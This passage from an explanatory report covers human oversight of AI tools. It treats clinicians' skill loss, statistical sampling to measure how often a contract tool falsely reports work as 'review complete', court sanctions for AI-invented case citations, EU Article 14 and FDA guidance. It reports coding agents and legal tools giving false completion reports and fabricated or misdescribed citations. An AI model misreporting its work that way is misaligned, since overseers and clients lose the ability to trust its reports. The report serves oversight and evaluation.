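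Asking people about skill loss is less reliable than testing them, but it may show where to test. Scientific American cites a 2026 survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Ehsan and colleagues noticed the problem in radiation oncology because clinicians mentioned it while the hospital's figures were still improving. They then added a display that showed who had changed a treatment plan, when and why, so that clinicians could compare the AI's proposal with their colleagues' reasoning. They report that this helped with overreliance, but that doesn't show that it restored lost skill.

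### What hospitals did in 2026

Some hospitals are acting without waiting for better evidence. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement as they introduce AI. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines every AI tool before trainees may use it. Banner's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

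It makes sense for a hospital or firm to decide which skills staff must keep when it reviews an AI tool, before introducing it. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, raised that question at a *Newsweek* conference and observed that everyone is uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable. Staff using an endoscopy tool might still need to be able to search the whole bowel wall unaided, but not to measure polyps by eye. Those using a contract tool might still need to notice what a contract leaves out, but not to remember the company's standard wording. The hospital or firm can then limit unaided practice and tests to the skills it has chosen.

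Managers still have to give up some output this year to protect skills that will matter after they have moved on. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to how well staff can work unaided several years later, much as companies delay paying out shares to executives. They offer no evidence that this works, and it would require regular tests of unaided work, which most employers do not yet run.

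## Accepting the tool and answering for its results

A law firm that has chosen a contract tool and arranged for lawyers to check its work still has to decide whether the tool is good enough to use. The firm can run a trial on its own contracts and check how often the review is complete when the tool marks it "review complete". The vendor's success rate is not enough to decide this, because it usually comes from tests unlike the firm's own work.

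### Checking a random sample

1. Before the trial, the firm writes down what counts as a false completion report and how to grade it. A report that miscounts the clauses it compared might be minor, and one that hides an unread schedule severe.
2. Software draws the sample at random from every job the tool reported as finished. If the vendor or the lawyers chose the jobs, they might favour the tidy ones.
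3. Experts receive the original instructions, the finished work and the log of opened files, but not the tool's report. They record what the tool did and what it left undone. A confident write-up could otherwise sway them.
4. Someone else compares their record with the tool's report and counts the false reports at each grade.

Suppose the experts check 300 reports and find no false one. If the true rate were 1 per cent, a random sample of 300 would contain none only 4.9 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The firm can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If n reports contain no false one, the upper limit on the true rate p comes from

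**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports are false, the firm needs to check about 3,000 without finding a false one, and more if it finds any.

| False reports found | Upper limit after 300 checks | Checks needed to show a rate below 1% | Checks needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 | 6,300 |
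| 3 | 2.6% | 775 | 7,750 |

The firm should decide in advance how many reports to sample and how many false ones it will tolerate. Someone who keeps adding reports until the result looks good is much more likely to accept a bad tool.

If each check takes an hour, 300 checks would take a lawyer about eight working weeks, and 3,000 would take more than a year and a half. Few firms will pay for the larger sample unless a program can do the checking. But bad tools usually fail much sooner. If one in nine "done" messages is false, the first 26 will include at least one false message 95 per cent of the time. A firm can start by checking 30 messages and continue only if none is false.

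A strict test also rejects some good tools. A tool whose true rate of false reports is 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would produce at least one false report in 78 per cent of samples of 300. The firm can allow one or two false reports if it is willing to check a larger sample.

Grading false claims by severity matters because minor ones are so common that a firm that tolerated none would reject almost every coding agent. If severe false reports occurred at the 1.8 per cent rate that Transluce found in public coding sessions, a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain one. At 0.1 per cent, the rate in Transluce's own sessions, the sample would contain none about three-quarters of the time, so a clean sample does not show that the tool never makes severe false reports.

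The limit of 1 per cent also applies only to the mix of work in the sample. If just 15 of the 300 contracts were financing agreements, finding no false reports shows only that the rate for financing agreements is below about 18 per cent. The 1 per cent limit also holds only if the experts notice every false report. If they notice 80 per cent, the limit rises to 1.25 per cent. The firm can estimate the share they notice by adding some reports it knows to be false. It also has to count finished jobs, because a tool that failed every job and reported each failure would never make a false report.

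A major update calls for a new sample, because the old one was taken before the tool changed. Between updates, 25 random checks a month add up to 300 a year.

### Signs of trouble in use

The firm's records can show that lawyers have stopped checking. An approval rate near 100 per cent is a warning unless the tool is nearly perfect. Suppose the firm estimates from its monthly samples that 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, but lawyers reject only two of every 1,000. They are catching at most 4 per cent of the errors, and less if either rejection was a mistake.

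Review times can show the same thing. A 40-page contract with 300 words per page takes an hour to read at 200 words a minute. A lawyer who approves the tool's review of it after 90 seconds has not read the contract, and may not have read the tool's report either. A long review time proves less, since the lawyer may have left the file open while doing something else.

The most serious sign is that clients, opposing lawyers or courts find the errors first. If reviewers catch 30 errors in a quarter and outsiders find another 20, the reviewers missed at least 40 per cent, because outsiders may find more later. A firm should keep one list of errors that records who found each one and when.

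None of these signs proves that a particular lawyer is careless. The quota may be too high, or the tool may have improved. The firm can find out by planting errors or by timing a proper check. It should also decide beforehand who has the authority to pause the tool, so that nobody has to argue about it during a deal.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

The best public record of experts answering for a tool's mistakes comes from courts. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known American example, a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven cases that did not exist. One named a real judge as a member of its invented panel, as federal appeals judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) recalls in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. The *Mata* court sanctioned two lawyers and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

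Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it held 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data and analysed the database's records. In the United Kingdom, the barrister Matthew Lee's separate count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the same month.

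Most of the people involved were representing themselves. Of the American entries, 885 concerned such people and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 led to a professional sanction. Where a lawyer had to pay, the median amount was $3,000.

The database shows that three years of publicity and penalties have not stopped lawyers from filing invented cases. It cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. Judges may also be looking harder for fakes than they did in 2023.

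### What courts require of the person who signs

In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained at length who is responsible in *LNU v. Blanche*, a case about two lawyers at a California immigration firm. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the firm's briefs and chose the cases to cite. The firm said it banned AI and told the writers to check their citations, but no licensed lawyer read the cited cases.

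One brief cited two cases that did not exist and attributed quotations to real cases that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not mention the fakes in their reply. One of the firm's lawyers noticed two of them while preparing for the hearing, and the firm told the court they were typing errors. It offered two real cases with similar names as replacements, but neither supported the argument. At the hearing, the lawyer denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded it was possible.

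ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports that the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, even though their clients had won the appeal. The ruling sets out what a lawyer has to do.

1. Lawyers may use AI. They break the rules when they sign and file something false, whether the mistake came from a machine or a person.
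2. The signer must read every authority that the document cites, and make sure it is real, correctly attributed and accurately described.
3. Handing the checking to a subordinate is no excuse, and neither is a ban on AI that the subordinate ignored.
4. A lawyer who discovers an invented case must immediately tell the court and the other side, and say where it came from.

The second duty requires much more than checking that a case exists. The Ninth Circuit warned that real cases misdescribed by a tool may be more dangerous in the long run than invented ones, because nobody can spot a misdescription without reading the case. In 2024 tests, research tools made for lawyers gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those tools are now old, and the court accepted that newer ones may do better.

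Honesty after the errors are discovered affects the penalty. In *Fletcher*, Elrod listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware judge found three lawyers in breach but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), Ohio's Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a lawyer in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations.

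Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rule. The court in *Fletcher* considered making lawyers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its text. Many of the 13 public comments objected that lawyers already had to file accurate documents, and the court dropped the idea. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to another set of court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

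Contract review has no equivalent of a judge who looks up every citation. If a tool misses the schedule on lost data, the mistake may stay hidden until the data is lost. A firm can still adopt the courts' rule by having a named lawyer sign each review and by defining what the signature means. It could mean, for example, that the lawyer has read every clause on liability and every schedule the tool did not open.

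### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. *Article 14* (European Commission, text as of July 2026) covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in recruitment. A tool that reviews commercial contracts is probably outside that group, but the article is still a useful list of what oversight involves.

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

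- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output; and
- stop it safely.

The rule is stricter for identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

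These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports both dates.

Article 14 requires overseers to have the right abilities but sets no standard for their results. A provider could give overseers a manual, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and they might still catch only one error in ten. Knowing about the bias is a particularly weak safeguard because it does not show people which answers are wrong. The article also barely addresses workload, which the employer controls, not the provider.

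### The FDA's guidance on clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, US law has exempted software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance issued in its current form on 29 January, explains these conditions.

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
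2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports a clinician's decision and does not replace or direct the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not mainly rely on the software.

A mammography tool fails the first condition, so it remains a device no matter how well its results are explained. Software that meets the first three conditions is still a device unless it also meets the fourth. The FDA recommends telling clinicians in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how its developers built it and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also show what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted test result.

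The FDA considers how much the software automates and how urgent the decision is, because it says automation bias grows when people have to act fast. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, since the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A program that predicts heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may not be regulated as a device, but it is regulated as one if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

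The guidance is more relaxed about single recommendations. In principle, software that gives one specific answer fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is a program that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This exception makes sense when only one drug is suitable. But if the software wrongly excludes alternatives, the clinician sees a single answer and has to notice that other suitable drugs are missing.

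A bigger weakness is that the fourth condition concerns what clinicians can review, not what they actually review. In experiments, explanations often made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but it does not set a minimum share of the software's errors that clinicians must catch. The guidance is also non-binding, so developers can propose other ways to meet the law.

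The FDA has not yet settled how to treat devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper and asked for comments (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the discussion paper's main idea, which is to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants refinements. Draft guidance should follow over the next year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

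### Whether requiring oversight makes things worse

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm.

1. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them. The evidence suggests that they mostly cannot.
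2. A requirement for oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so a government can adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable if it worked alone.
3. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. The agency that chose the algorithm and the company that sold it escape.

Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

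The invented-citation cases do not fit Green's third step well. Anyone can find out in minutes whether a case exists, and the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* could have refused to sign a brief whose cases nobody had read, so it was fair to blame them. It would be much less fair to blame a junior lawyer whose quota left no time for a proper check. Whether signers deserve the blame depends on whether they had the time, knowledge and authority to check.

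The best reply to Green is that the law can require oversight to show measured results. This builds on Green's own proposal that agencies present evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and let the public review that evidence. A rule could require the final error rate, measured under the normal workload, to be lower with oversight than without it. Overseers who add more errors than they remove would fail that rule, even if they had every ability that Article 14 lists.

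Such a rule would have weaknesses. An organisation could test its overseers on easy cases or on a quiet day, so someone independent should draw the sample. A small practice may not have enough cases to measure anything, and might have to share results with others that use the same tool. Even 3,000 checks without an error are little evidence against a failure that happens once in 50,000 jobs. Measurement also cannot settle whether a government should use an algorithm at all for some decisions, such as whom to imprison, which was part of Green's concern.

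Measured results would still make it harder to shift the blame, because they would show whether a manager kept a quota after learning how many errors got through under it.
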